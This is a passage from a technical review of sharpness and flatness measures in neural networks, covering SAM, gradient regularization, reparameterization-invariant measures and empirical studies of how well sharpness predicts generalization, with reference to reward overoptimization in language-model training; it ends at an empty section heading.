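Foret and colleagues motivate SAM with a PAC-Bayes bound. Their proof first bounds the test loss using average-case sharpness under Gaussian noise, then replaces the average with the larger worst case, so it gives no reason to prefer the worst case to the average. The algorithm also departs from its stated objective. The uphill step finds the highest nearby point only if the loss is nearly linear over that distance, and the downhill step ignores how w′ moves when w does. When Foret and colleagues restored the missing terms, results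 got worse, so SAM's success is not clean evidence that lowering worst-case sharpness helps.

For a standard image classifier trained for 200 passes on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, SAM lowered the test error from 18.8% to 16.5%. Each SAM update requires two gradients, so Foret and colleagues gave ordinary training up to twice as many passes through the data.

### Gradient regularization

Another way to look for flat regions is to penalize steepness directly. Gradient regularization minimizes L(w) + (γ/2)‖∇L(w)‖², where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the penalty is γ times the Hessian multiplied by ∇L(w). Nobody needs to write out the whole Hessian to calculate this product, because it can be estimated from the change in the gradient over a short uphill step of size ε:

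H∇L(w) ≈ [∇L(w + ε∇L(w)) − ∇L(w)] / ε.

Adding this to the ordinary gradient gives the direction for the update:

(1 − γ/ε) ∇L(w) + (γ/ε) ∇L(w + ε∇L(w)).

If γ = ε, the first term vanishes, leaving only the gradient at the uphill point, as in SAM. The two updates then differ only in the length of the uphill step, which is ε‖∇L(w)‖ here and ρ in SAM. Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* that the updates become identical if ε and γ are both reset to ρ/‖∇L(w)‖ at every step. Ackermann and colleagues use this finite-difference method to train language models, with the average proxy reward in place of the loss.

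Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, penalize the length of the gradient instead of its square. Their update is a weighted mix of the gradients at w and at the uphill point, while SAM puts all the weight on the uphill gradient. On CIFAR-100 with the same type of classifier, the test error was 19.0% with ordinary training, 16.5% with SAM and 16.0% with their best mix. Their method has one more setting to tune than SAM, which gives it an advantage in this comparison. With an older network and stronger data augmentation, however, SAM raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 5.3% to 6.2%.

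Karakida and colleagues estimate that the finite-difference method takes 6 matrix multiplications per layer, compared with 9 for calculating the penalty's gradient exactly and 3 for ordinary training. It also gave higher test accuracy than the exact calculation, and did best with fairly large steps, around ε = 0.1. Their explanation is that the finite difference averages the curvature along the whole uphill step, so a longer step takes in more of the surrounding loss landscape. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) finds that the exact calculation improves generalization too, so the averaging can't account for all of the penalty's benefit.

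### Small gradients and flat neighbourhoods

Zhao and colleagues argue that a small gradient means a flat surface, because the loss can't change by more than the steepest gradient along the way times the distance travelled. This is correct if the gradient is small throughout the neighbourhood. But they then shrink the neighbourhood to a point and use the gradient there, which doesn't determine the gradient a short distance away. At the bottom of a valley with λ = 100, the gradient is 0, but at a distance of 0.1 it is 10. This flaw in the argument matters for reward training because Ackermann and colleagues rely on it to connect gradient regularization to flat optima.

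The gradient norm falls to zero once a network reaches zero training loss, as Karakida and colleagues note, so its final value can't show whether the network generalizes well.

During training, however, the penalty is larger in a sharp valley than in a flat one at the same loss. In the valley ½λx², the squared gradient is λ²x², which equals 2λL, so at a given loss L the penalty is proportional to the curvature λ. With γ = 0.01 and a loss of 0.5, the penalty adds 0.5 in a valley with λ = 100 and 0.005 in one with λ = 1. It vanishes at the bottom of both, but by then it may already have steered training toward the flatter one.

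*Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) shows that ordinary gradient descent contains a weak version of this penalty. Because gradient descent moves in discrete steps, it approximately follows the smooth downhill path of a slightly different surface, L(w) + (h/4)‖∇L(w)‖², where h is the learning rate. A larger learning rate therefore penalizes steep slopes more strongly. To test whether the penalty itself helps, Barrett and Dherin added it explicitly when training an image classifier, and test accuracy rose.

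The effect does not help training escape a valley, and it can't lead to a flatter minimum if all the minima are equally flat. It works best where minima form a connected set with varying curvature, which is common in networks with more weights than necessary.

Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model that has two weights, a and b, and predicts abx from an input x. If the only training example is x = 1 with the answer 1, every pair of weights with ab = 1 is a minimum with zero loss. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at such a minimum is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 25 at (5, 0.2). Training with larger learning rates reached minima with smaller a² + b², as the theory predicts. But the output depends only on the product ab, so the models at (1, 1) and (5, 0.2) give the same answer to every input, although the second is more than twelve times as sharp.

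## How rescaling the weights changes sharpness, and measures that do not change

Barrett and Dherin's two-weight model predicts abx, so we can multiply a and divide b by the same number to make the minimum as sharp as we like without changing the model's predictions. With the loss ½(ab − 1)², the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a minimum rises from 2 at (1, 1) to 100.01 at (10, 0.1) and about a million at (1000, 0.001). *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that many practical networks have the same property, and that most definitions of flatness therefore can't explain on their own why some networks generalize better than others.

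### Rescaling a ReLU network

Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and output 0 otherwise. If we multiply the weights going into such a unit by a positive number α, its output grows by the same factor. Dividing the weights that lead out of it by α cancels the change. For example, suppose a unit receives 3 and has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. It sends 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 to the next layer. With α = 10, the weights become 20 and 0.05, and the unit still sends 3.

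Dinh and colleagues apply this to whole layers, multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α. The network still gives the same output for every input, so its test error can't change. But the gradient for the first layer is divided by α and its curvature by α², while the gradient and curvature for the second are multiplied by those factors. With α = 0.001, the curvature in the first layer's weights becomes a million times as large. So if one network generalizes better than another, we can always rescale the better one to make it the sharper one, whether we measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue or the trace.

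In deeper networks, rescaling can create many steep directions, so even a measure based on all the Hessian's eigenvalues can be unreliable. For example, if the Hessian has 50,000 nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has 10,000 weights, some rescaling makes at least 40,000 of the eigenvalues as large as we like.

Rescaling also changes worst-case sharpness. Dinh and colleagues shrink the first layer until its length is ρ, the size of the largest change the measure allows. An allowed change can then set the whole layer to zero, which makes the network give the same answer to every input. In the two-weight model with ρ = 0.1, the worst change at (1, 1) raises the loss by about 0.011. At (10, 0.1), a change of the same length can double b or set it to zero, and either raises the loss by 0.5. Keskar and colleagues let each weight move in proportion to |wᵢ| + 1, which only partly corrects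 the problem. Under their limits, (10, 0.1) is still about nine times as sharp as (1, 1).

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber define flatness as the size of the connected region around a minimum where the error is similar. In the two-weight model, the points where ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1 form a strip that extends forever along the curve ab = 1. The strip narrows, but too slowly for its area to be finite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the region also has infinite volume for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, except those where a whole layer is zero. By this definition all these minima are infinitely flat, so it can't rank them.

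They did not find a ReLU rescaling that breaks a variant from Keskar and colleagues that searches for the worst change in only a random subset of directions.

### Changing the coordinates

The rescaling argument depends on the type of unit, but Dinh and colleagues also give an argument that applies to any model. Suppose a loss has two minima, at w = 1 and w = 8, with the same curvature λ. Now write the weight as w = u³ and treat u as the parameter. The minima are at u = 1 and u = 2, and the models are the same as before. But a small step in u moves w three times as far at u = 1 and twelve times as far at u = 2, so the curvatures become 9λ and 144λ. The second minimum is now 16 times as sharp as the first, and a different choice of coordinates could make the first one sharper instead.

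Developers make such choices in practice when they use weight normalization, a common technique that represents a group of weights as a length s times a direction v/‖v‖. Multiplying v by 10 does not change the network's outputs, but it divides the curvature with respect to v by 100.

Rescaling a network's inputs also changes how steeply its output varies with them. Preprocessing steps such as standardizing pixel values rescale the inputs, so reward sharpness, measured by changing the pixels that a reward model scores, depends on the choice of scale.

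### What this refutes

Raw flatness (any of the measures above without a correction for scale) can't by itself cause good generalization. Test error depends only on the function a network computes, and two networks that compute the same function can differ in raw flatness. A raw sharpness value also means little unless we know how the weights are scaled.

The PAC-Bayes bound still holds when the weights are rescaled because it is only an upper bound on generalization error. For a sharp network, the bound is large, which makes it true but uninformative. Dinh and colleagues think the confusion about flatness began with arguments of this type. The KL divergence between two distributions over weights stays the same when we rewrite both in new coordinates, but flatness can change.

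The argument does not rule out a correlation between flatness and generalization, and Dinh and colleagues grant that, among the minima that standard training finds, those that generalize well tend to be flatter. The two-weight model suggests how raw sharpness could remain meaningful among those minima. If training takes very small steps, a² − b² stays constant, because the loss depends only on ab and so a² and b² change at the same rate. A run that starts at (0.6, 0.5) ends near (1.03, 0.97), where the largest eigenvalue is 2.003, and no run from a similar starting point will get near (10, 0.1). But a run that starts at (5, 0.1) ends with an eigenvalue of about 25 and the same predictions. Raw sharpness is therefore safest for comparing runs that share an architecture and a starting scale.

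The gradient norm, the candidate warning sign in reward training that takes the least compute, also changes when the weights are rescaled. If two copies of the model both predict 0.9 instead of 1, one with weights (0.9, 1) and the other with (9, 0.1), their gradient norms are 0.13 and 0.90. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) plots the ordinary gradient norm and a corrected version for a model of the same form. Only the corrected version stays constant along each curve of equivalent weights. One such correction multiplies each component of the gradient by the corresponding weight, which gives a norm of 0.127 for both copies.

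### Adaptive sharpness

Kwon and colleagues (2021) proposed measuring every change as a fraction of the weight it applies to. Adaptive sharpness, in the form that da Silva and colleagues give, is the largest value of L(w + v) − L(w) for any change v that satisfies

√(Σ (vᵢ/|wᵢ|)²) ≤ ρ.

Under adaptive sharpness, a weight of 10 may move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. In the two-weight model, raising both weights by 10% raises the prediction by 21% at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the two points have exactly the same adaptive sharpness. For small ρ, the calculation amounts to multiplying each row and column of the Hessian by the size of the corresponding weight. At both points, the result is a 2×2 matrix of ones, whose largest eigenvalue is 2.

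Adaptive sharpness stays the same under any rescaling that multiplies individual weights by positive numbers and leaves the network's function unchanged. This includes every change Dinh and colleagues made to ReLU networks. But adaptive sharpness can change when weights are mixed or shifted, even if the function stays the same, and language models allow both kinds of change.

### Relative flatness

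Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, keep the Hessian and multiply by the size of the weights afterwards. For layer l they calculate

κ = ‖w_l‖² × λ_max(H_l),

where H_l is the Hessian for that layer's weights alone. If a rescaling makes the layer's weights 10 times as large, the curvature falls by a factor of 100, ‖w_l‖² rises by a factor of 100, and κ stays the same. In the two-weight model each layer has one weight, and κ is a²b² = 1 for both layers at every minimum. A second version uses the trace in place of the largest eigenvalue.

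Both versions are invariant to rescaling whole layers, but not to rescaling a single unit within a layer. Petzka and colleagues define another measure that is invariant to rescaling a single unit, wⱼᵀHⱼwⱼ, where wⱼ contains the weights going into unit j and Hⱼ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to those weights.

In linear regression, κ reduces to a constant times ‖w‖², the penalty used in ridge regression. Relative flatness thus combines curvature with the size of the weights. Neyshabur and colleagues had argued that a useful measure must do this.

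To test relative flatness, Petzka and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with four ways of setting the initial weights and four batch sizes, training each combination nine times. Across these 144 networks, the trace version for the last hidden layer correlated at 0.91 with the gap between test and training loss. They then rescaled the layers of each network by random factors between 5 and 25. The correlation stayed the same for relative flatness but became very weak for the raw Hessian measures. This confirms Dinh and colleagues' point on trained networks, though ordinary training would not rescale layers this way. The batch size and learning rate varied together, so the correlation doesn't show that flatness caused the smaller gap.

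A later paper by Petzka and colleagues, *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2021), gives the idea a theoretical basis. According to da Silva and colleagues, the paper splits the generalization gap into two terms. The first is for how well the training data represent the task, and the second is for how well the network tolerates changes to its internal features. Relative flatness concerns the second term.

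### A bound that lost the invariance

Researchers can easily lose exact invariance when they replace a measure with one that takes less compute. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives an example from the last layer of a classifier. This layer multiplies the network's features by one row of weights per class to get a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same vector to every row shifts all the scores by the same amount, which doesn't change the probabilities. For instance, scores of 100 and 101 give the same probabilities as scores of 0 and 1.

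The exact relative flatness of the last layer depends on how much the rows differ from one another, so the shift doesn't affect it. But some recent studies use an upper bound that includes the squared size of every row. With a single feature equal to 1, the rows (0, 1) contribute 1 to this bound and the rows (100, 101) contribute 20,201. Opazo subtracts the average row before calculating the bound. Both pairs then become (−0.5, 0.5), which contributes 0.5, the lowest value any shift can produce.

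The discrepancy was small in ordinary training. In five image classifiers, the uncorrected bound started 10% to 12% above the corrected one, and the gap narrowed during training. However, the standard convention of setting the row for one class to zero doubles the bound on average.

The problem becomes more serious if the bound is part of the training objective. Opazo took 45 pairs of models with the same probabilities, shifted one model in each pair so that its bound was 100 times as large, and gave both a single training update that included the bound. After the update, the two models in every pair gave different probabilities. In the five pairs of fully trained image classifiers, some probabilities differed by 0.99 or more. With the corrected bound, the probabilities within each pair still matched almost to the limits of numerical precision. The shift was deliberately extreme, but Opazo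 also proves that adjusting the strength of the penalty generally can't fix the problem when there are three or more classes.

In another test, Opazo trained small networks that memorize their training data long before they generalize, and held the uncorrected bound at about 100 times its usual value throughout training without changing anything else. In each of the five pairs, both networks began to generalize at the same step. This shows directly that a measure that isn't invariant can change about 100-fold without affecting generalization.

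### Making the metric explicit

Curvature is the rise in loss per squared distance, so measuring it requires a rule for distances between weights, called a metric. Most papers on flatness use straight-line distance without saying so. If we switch coordinates and then apply straight-line distance to the new numbers, we change the metric as well as the notation.

Kristiadi and colleagues (2023) showed that sharpness doesn't depend on the coordinates if we state the metric and convert it along with everything else. In the example with w = u³, a small step in u at u = 2 moves w twelve times as far, so we have to count the step as twelve times its length. The curvature of 144λ is then divided by 144, and both minima have curvature λ again.

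The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) still differ in sharpness after we convert the metric, because they are different points in the same coordinates and ordinary distance applies to both. Da Silva and colleagues distinguish between changing coordinates and moving between equivalent points on a single surface. To make equivalent points equally sharp, the metric must vary from point to point in a way that offsets the rescaling. Adaptive sharpness uses such a metric, since it measures each step relative to the current weight.

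### Fisher-based sharpness

Another way to choose a metric is to ask how much a change to the weights affects the network's outputs. The Fisher information matrix, G, records this for models that output probabilities. For a small change v, the KL divergence between the old and new output distributions is about ½vᵀGv. Jang and colleagues (2022) built an invariant sharpness measure on this matrix. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, use the form

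tr(G⁻¹H),

which adds up the curvature of the loss per unit of change in the outputs.

At a minimum of the loss, a smooth change of coordinates multiplies G and H by the same pair of matrices, one on the left and one on the right. These factors cancel in the product G⁻¹H, except for a matrix and its inverse at the two ends, which do not affect the trace. The measure is therefore unchanged by any smooth change of coordinates, including the rescalings above.

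The proof assumes that G has an inverse, but it has none for networks with a rescaling symmetry. Moving along the curve ab = 1 changes no outputs, so that movement has zero length under G, which means G can't be inverted. We can avoid this by ignoring such directions. Ahmed and colleagues instead add a small constant to G, and they keep only its diagonal to save computation. They acknowledge that the result is only approximately invariant. It changed when they rescaled the layers of a network, though much less than the raw trace did.

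In one simple case, the exact measure is invariant but uninformative. When the loss is squared error and the network fits its training data exactly, G and H are the same matrix, provided we calculate G on the training inputs and assume unit noise in the answers. Then tr(G⁻¹H) is the number of independent directions that affect the outputs, which is 1 at every minimum of the two-weight model. Two large networks with the same number of such directions would get the same value, even if one generalized well and the other badly.

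Ahmed and colleagues derive a PAC-Bayes bound to link their measure to test error. But the bound as printed gets smaller as sharpness rises, and they claim the opposite in the text next to it, so the bound doesn't support the link.

### Attention layers and quotient spaces

In transformers, the networks behind current language models, we can change the weights without changing the output in many more ways than ReLU rescaling allows. Attention layers compute how relevant each earlier word is using the product of two weight matrices, and the result depends only on that product. If we multiply one matrix by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse, suitably transposed, the product stays the same. When the two weight matrices are square, half of their degrees of freedom are redundant. Low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that many developers train instead of the full model,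 have the same symmetry.

Adaptive sharpness doesn't correct for this mixing. In a model whose output is g₁h₁ + g₂h₂, again with a target of 1, the weights g = (1, 0), h = (1, 0) produce an output of 1. Mixing can turn them into g = (1, 1), h = (2, −1), which also produce an output of 1. For small ρ, adaptive sharpness is proportional to 2(g₁h₁)² + 2(g₂h₂)². This expression equals 2 for the first set of weights and 10 for the second.

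Da Silva and colleagues remove the redundancy by treating all the weight settings that a symmetry connects as one point in a new space, called a quotient space. They split each small change to the weights into a part that moves between equivalent settings and a part that changes the function. They discard the first part and measure the second with a metric that takes the same value at equivalent settings. Starting from the trained weights, they follow geodesics, the straightest possible paths in the quotient space, and look for the highest loss that a path of length ρ can reach. They call the result geodesic sharpness.

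In the two-weight model, with the metric that measures each step as a fraction of its weight, a geodesic multiplies both weights by e^(Bt), where t is the position along the path and B sets the speed. Replacing e^(Bt) with its first-order approximation, 1 + Bt, gives the straight-line changes used in adaptive sharpness. Da Silva and colleagues report that this approximation is too crude for transformers, and that finding a correlation with generalization requires higher-order terms.

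Da Silva and colleagues tested geodesic sharpness on small linear networks trained on synthetic data and on large pretrained transformers for images and text. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which counts how often two measures put a pair of models in the same order. In the transformers, geodesic sharpness correlated more strongly with generalization than adaptive sharpness or any other measure they knew of. It requires gradients but not the Hessian, so it is practical for large models. It assumes that the attention matrices have no redundant columns, and they add a small constant to handle cases where this fails.

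Two papers from 2026 develop the quotient approach further. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer and measure distance by how much the outputs on a sample of inputs change. In their experiments, raw flatness varied between equivalent networks, and curvature on the quotient space better described how training proceeded. These results concern curvature and training dynamics, and are not evidence that the measure predicts test error. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) contains proofs that link flatness on a quotient space to stability, smoothness with respect to the input, and generalization.

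The table compares the measures by the changes they can withstand.

| Measure | Formula | Unaffected by | Affected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Hessian | λ_max(H) or tr(H) | reordering the units | any rescaling |
| Adaptive sharpness | worst rise in loss, with vᵢ measured relative to \|wᵢ\| | rescaling weights, units or layers | mixing in attention layers, softmax shifts |
| Relative flatness by layer | ‖w_l‖² λ_max(H_l) | rescaling layers | rescaling single units |
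| Relative flatness by unit | wⱼᵀHⱼwⱼ | rescaling units or layers | mixing in attention layers |
| Fisher-based sharpness | tr(G⁻¹H) | any smooth change of coordinates | approximations to G |
| Geodesic sharpness | worst rise in loss along geodesics of length ρ | every symmetry built into the quotient | symmetries left out of it |

### Invariant measures that disagree

Invariance answers the objection that a measure assigns different values to the same function, but it does not make the measure predictive. For example, the training loss and the number of training examples are both invariant to every change in this section, but we cannot use either to predict which of two networks with the same training loss and the same data will do better on new examples.

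Da Silva and colleagues say that several metrics can respect the same symmetry, so invariance does not single out one measure of sharpness. They use two such metrics. One divides the step in each weight by that weight. The other multiplies the step in each weight by its partner, so a step in a is multiplied by b and a step in b is multiplied by a. Equivalent networks are equally sharp under both metrics.

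The two metrics can still rank different networks in opposite orders. Consider a model with two inputs that predicts a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, and suppose that the products a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ fit the training data best at 10 and 1. Network A has reached 10.1 and 1, and network B has reached 10 and 1.5. For small ρ and uncorrelated inputs of equal size, da Silva and colleagues' formulas imply the following values, up to a constant for each metric:

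| Metric | Network A | Network B | Sharper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step divided by its own weight | 1.01 | 0.75 | A |
| Step multiplied by its partner | 0.1 | 0.5 | B |

The values in the lower row are the distances from the best fit, which we could have obtained from the training loss. Da Silva and colleagues compare choosing a metric to choosing a preconditioner, the rule an optimizer uses to scale its steps in different directions. A researcher who tries several metrics and reports the one with the highest correlation would need to confirm the result on new models.

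Ahmed and colleagues' measurements contain a similar disagreement between a Fisher-based and a raw measure. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, their Fisher-based sharpness was about 500 times the raw trace in every setting, so the two measures ranked the networks in the same order and the correction added nothing. On CIFAR-10 they compared networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent and with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight:

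| Optimizer | Fisher-based sharpness | Raw trace | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 386,247 | 826 | 80.3% |
| Adam | 226,738 | 1,158 | 79.4% |

The Adam network was flatter by the Fisher-based measure, but the network trained with gradient descent was flatter by the raw trace and had higher test accuracy. The difference in accuracy is less than one percentage point, and Ahmed and colleagues caution that the Fisher-based measure may not be comparable across optimizers. But a measure used to predict overoptimization would have to be comparable across runs with different training methods, like these two.

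The same experiments show that a failed run can have low sharpness. When Ahmed and colleagues raised the learning rate on CIFAR-10 from 0.01 to 0.1, the Fisher-based sharpness fell by three quarters, while test accuracy dropped from 80.7% to 60.9%. They attribute the drop to unstable training and conclude that the measure is informative only once a network has converged. Developers often stop reward training well before convergence to keep the true reward from falling.

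## How well sharpness predicts generalization in supervised learning

Comparing a few networks, as Ahmed and colleagues did, can't show how often a sharpness measure ranks networks correctly. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues at Google trained thousands to find out. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with every combination of three values for each of seven training settings, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000. They checked how well over 40 measures predicted the generalization gap, which is a network's error on new images minus its error on the training images.

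Training stopped for each network when its training loss fell to about 0.01. Stopping after a fixed number of steps would have left some networks fitting the training data better than others, and the training loss alone would then have predicted much of the generalization gap.

The most successful measure was a form of worst-case sharpness. It reflects how far the weights can move, each in proportion to its own size, before the training error reaches 10%. Its rank correlation with the generalization gap was 0.48, so it ordered about 74% of pairs of networks correctly. A well-known measure based on the size of the weight matrices had a correlation of −0.54, so it ordered most pairs incorrectly.

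A single correlation across all the networks can mislead, however. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that reflected only a network's depth and was otherwise random would have a correlation of 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in just one setting. The table shows the average rank correlation for each setting, alongside the correlation for a rule of thumb that requires no measurement of the network.

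| Setting that varied | Sharpness | Rule of thumb | The rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.57 | 0.65 | smaller is better |
| Dropout (randomly switching off units) | 0.15 | 0.97 | more is better |
| Learning rate | 0.76 | 0.73 | higher is better |
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.91 | deeper is better |
| Optimizer | 0.30 | −0.06 | gradient descent with momentum beats Adam |
| Weight decay (pulling weights toward zero) | 0.74 | 0.74 | more is better |
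| Width | 0.27 | 0.17 | wider is better |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.59 | |

The rules of thumb do slightly better on average, so a developer who knows the training settings learns little from sharpness about the effect of changing one of them. But sharpness is a single number, so we can use it to compare networks that differ in several settings at once. Jiang and colleagues also estimated that once we know any two settings, sharpness removes at least 5% of the remaining uncertainty about which of two networks has the smaller gap. That is a small amount, but no other measure did better.

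### Failures that an average conceals

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, judge each measure by its worst result, because a high average can hide a complete failure under some conditions. For example, a measure that puts every pair of networks in the right order in nine experiments and every pair in the wrong order in a tenth has an average rank correlation of 0.8, but it would always mislead someone working under the conditions of the tenth experiment.

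They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and tested 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs of networks. Each experiment compared two configurations that differed in one respect, such as three layers and four, with ten networks of each. Every measure had at least one experiment in which it was wrong, for all the pairs, about which network generalized better.

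The 24 measures included flatness measures from PAC-Bayes theory, which predicted generalization better than most when depth changed, but were erratic. One of them correctly predicted the effect of going from three layers to four, but its prediction for going from four to five was completely wrong. Almost all of its failures with depth came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted heavily.

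Dziugaite and colleagues also found that changing the width of these networks barely altered the generalization gap. Only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons showed a difference larger than the measurement noise. Jiang and colleagues did not filter out the comparisons below that noise level, so their low figures for width may partly reflect noise. *Position* (2025) also argues that many generalization measures are fragile.

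### Adaptive sharpness in larger networks

Both of these studies used small convolutional networks. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with transformers. They tested adaptive sharpness, which measures each change relative to the size of the weight. They looked for support for either the strong claim that sharpness and test error rise together, or the weaker claim that the flattest models generalize well, even if some sharp models do too. They compared only models with the same architecture and training data, which should have made generalization easier to predict.

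The scale of a classifier's outputs also affects sharpness. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its scores by 10 brings the training loss closer to zero and flattens the loss surface without changing its decisions. Adaptive sharpness doesn't correct for this, so they measured it both with and without converting the scores to a standard scale.

The largest test used 56 vision transformers that other researchers had trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors between 21.8% and 37.2%. With standardized scores, sharpness separated the models that used dropout or a related technique from the rest, but neither group had consistently lower test error. Without standardization, the flattest models tended to have the highest error.

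Next they tested 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. All but one had been trained further on ImageNet, with randomly chosen settings. Sharpness again did not identify the versions with the lowest error on ImageNet.

The cleanest test used 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed, so no training setting could influence both sharpness and error. They were about equally accurate on ordinary test questions, but their error ranged from 45% to 95% on one set designed to expose crude shortcuts. Despite this wide range, the correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04.

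Andriushchenko and colleagues then returned to CIFAR-10 to test whether transformers, large datasets or incomplete training explained their earlier results. They trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers, kept those with a training error of 1% or less, and tried 12 definitions of sharpness. Among convolutional networks that used the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images), sharper networks had higher test error. When they pooled the groups, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the measure. For the transformers, one version gave a correlation of −0.68, and models whose sharpness differed by a factor of ten often had the same test error.

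### Sharpness and the learning rate

In these CIFAR-10 experiments, sharpness correlated more strongly with the learning rate than with test error. Higher learning rates led to flatter networks, especially among networks trained with the same augmentation. In convolutional networks trained from scratch, a higher learning rate often improves generalization too, so flatness and low error appear together.

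A high learning rate probably helps because it adds noise to training. Batch size, momentum and weight decay also affect this noise, and studies of sharpness usually vary these same settings. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore suspect that many of the reported correlations reflect a single underlying trend. The results of Jiang and colleagues fit this explanation fairly well, since sharpness predicted generalization well when learning rate, batch size or weight decay varied, but badly when dropout varied.

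A simple model shows another reason why no definition of sharpness works everywhere. Suppose a model predicts β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄, and each coefficient β is the product of two weights. With a suitable rescaling, average-case sharpness is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and worst-case sharpness is the largest absolute value. Suppose one model has coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and another has (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The first has lower average-case sharpness (1 versus 2) but higher worst-case sharpness (1 versus 0.5). To choose between the measures, we would have to know something about the true relationship between the inputs and the output, because the average-case measure is the better guide if only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure is better if all of them matter about equally.

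Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 larger models of this type on a task where only a tenth of the inputs mattered. Even the right sharpness measure had a rank correlation of only about 0.8 with the test loss.

### Tests on shifted data

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the ImageNet classifiers on sketches, artistic renditions of objects, and photographs that classifiers often get wrong. For the fine-tuned CLIP models, the correlation between sharpness and error was consistently negative, so sharper models tended to make fewer mistakes. One might expect the opposite, because a change in the data shifts the loss surface, and a shift should raise the loss less in a flat valley.

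Their explanation again involves the learning rate. CLIP's original training data was much larger and more varied than ImageNet, which made its internal features robust. A higher learning rate leads to a flatter model but preserves less of those features, so the flatter models did worse in this case.

Supervised learning most resembles reward training when a model is tested on data from a different distribution than its training data. During reward training, the reward model has to score responses that become less and less like those it was trained on.

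The comparison has limits. The shift in reward training is probably more damaging, because training pushes the policy toward whatever responses the reward model overrates, whereas nobody drew the sketches to fool a particular classifier. Also, the sharpness of interest is often the policy's, but the reward model is the one that has to score unfamiliar responses accurately.

Even so, fine-tuning CLIP resembles training a policy, because both start with a capable pretrained model and move away from it. If flatter policies have also moved furthest, flatness could correlate with more overoptimization. A study of reward training would need to compare policies at the same KL divergence to rule this out.

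### Flat networks that memorize

In most of these experiments, sharpness failed to predict generalization partly because some sharp models generalize well. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) shows that whether the flattest models always generalize well depends on small details of the network.

In the experiments, each input is a list of 30 numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and trains on 100 of the about one billion possible inputs. The measure of sharpness is the trace of the Hessian.

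A network can fit the training data by memorizing it, with one hidden unit per example. The unit for a training example multiplies each number in the input by the corresponding number in that example, adds up the 30 products, subtracts 29, and applies a ReLU. If the input is the example itself, the sum is 30 and the unit outputs 1. For any other input, the sum is at most 28, so the unit outputs 0. The unit's outgoing weight is the correct answer, 1 or −1. This network gives the correct answer for all 100 training examples and outputs 0 for everything else.

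We could also solve the task properly with four hidden units, one for each combination of signs of the first two numbers. For example, the unit for (1, 1) computes x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is 1 if both numbers are 1 and negative otherwise. This network classifies all billion inputs correctly.

If we rescale the units suitably, both networks have a trace of 4√31, or about 22.3, and no network that fits the training data can have a lower one. At zero training loss, the trace depends only on how much changes in the weights affect the outputs for the training examples. In both networks, exactly one unit responds to each training example, with the same strength. The trace doesn't measure what the networks do on other inputs, so it can't distinguish memorizing the examples from learning the rule.

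The memorizing network needs the constant −29, which is called a bias. Without biases, a unit that stays silent for one input will respond to the opposite input, except when its sum is exactly zero, so it can't single out one example. Wen and colleagues prove that without biases all the flattest networks generalize, provided that the number of training examples is somewhat larger than the length of the input. They then trained three kinds of network with SAM, using one example per update:

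| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Solution that SAM found |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | yes | generalizes perfectly |
| Biases | no | generalizes poorly |
| Biases and simplified layer normalization | no | generalizes almost perfectly |

In the network with biases, SAM found a much flatter solution than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay, but SAM's solution did much worse on new inputs. The network in the last row also divides the hidden layer's outputs by their overall size. It too has a memorizing solution that is as flat as possible, but SAM found a solution that generalizes. Low sharpness can't explain why SAM succeeded there, and Wen and colleagues don't know what does.

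### A counterexample without hidden layers

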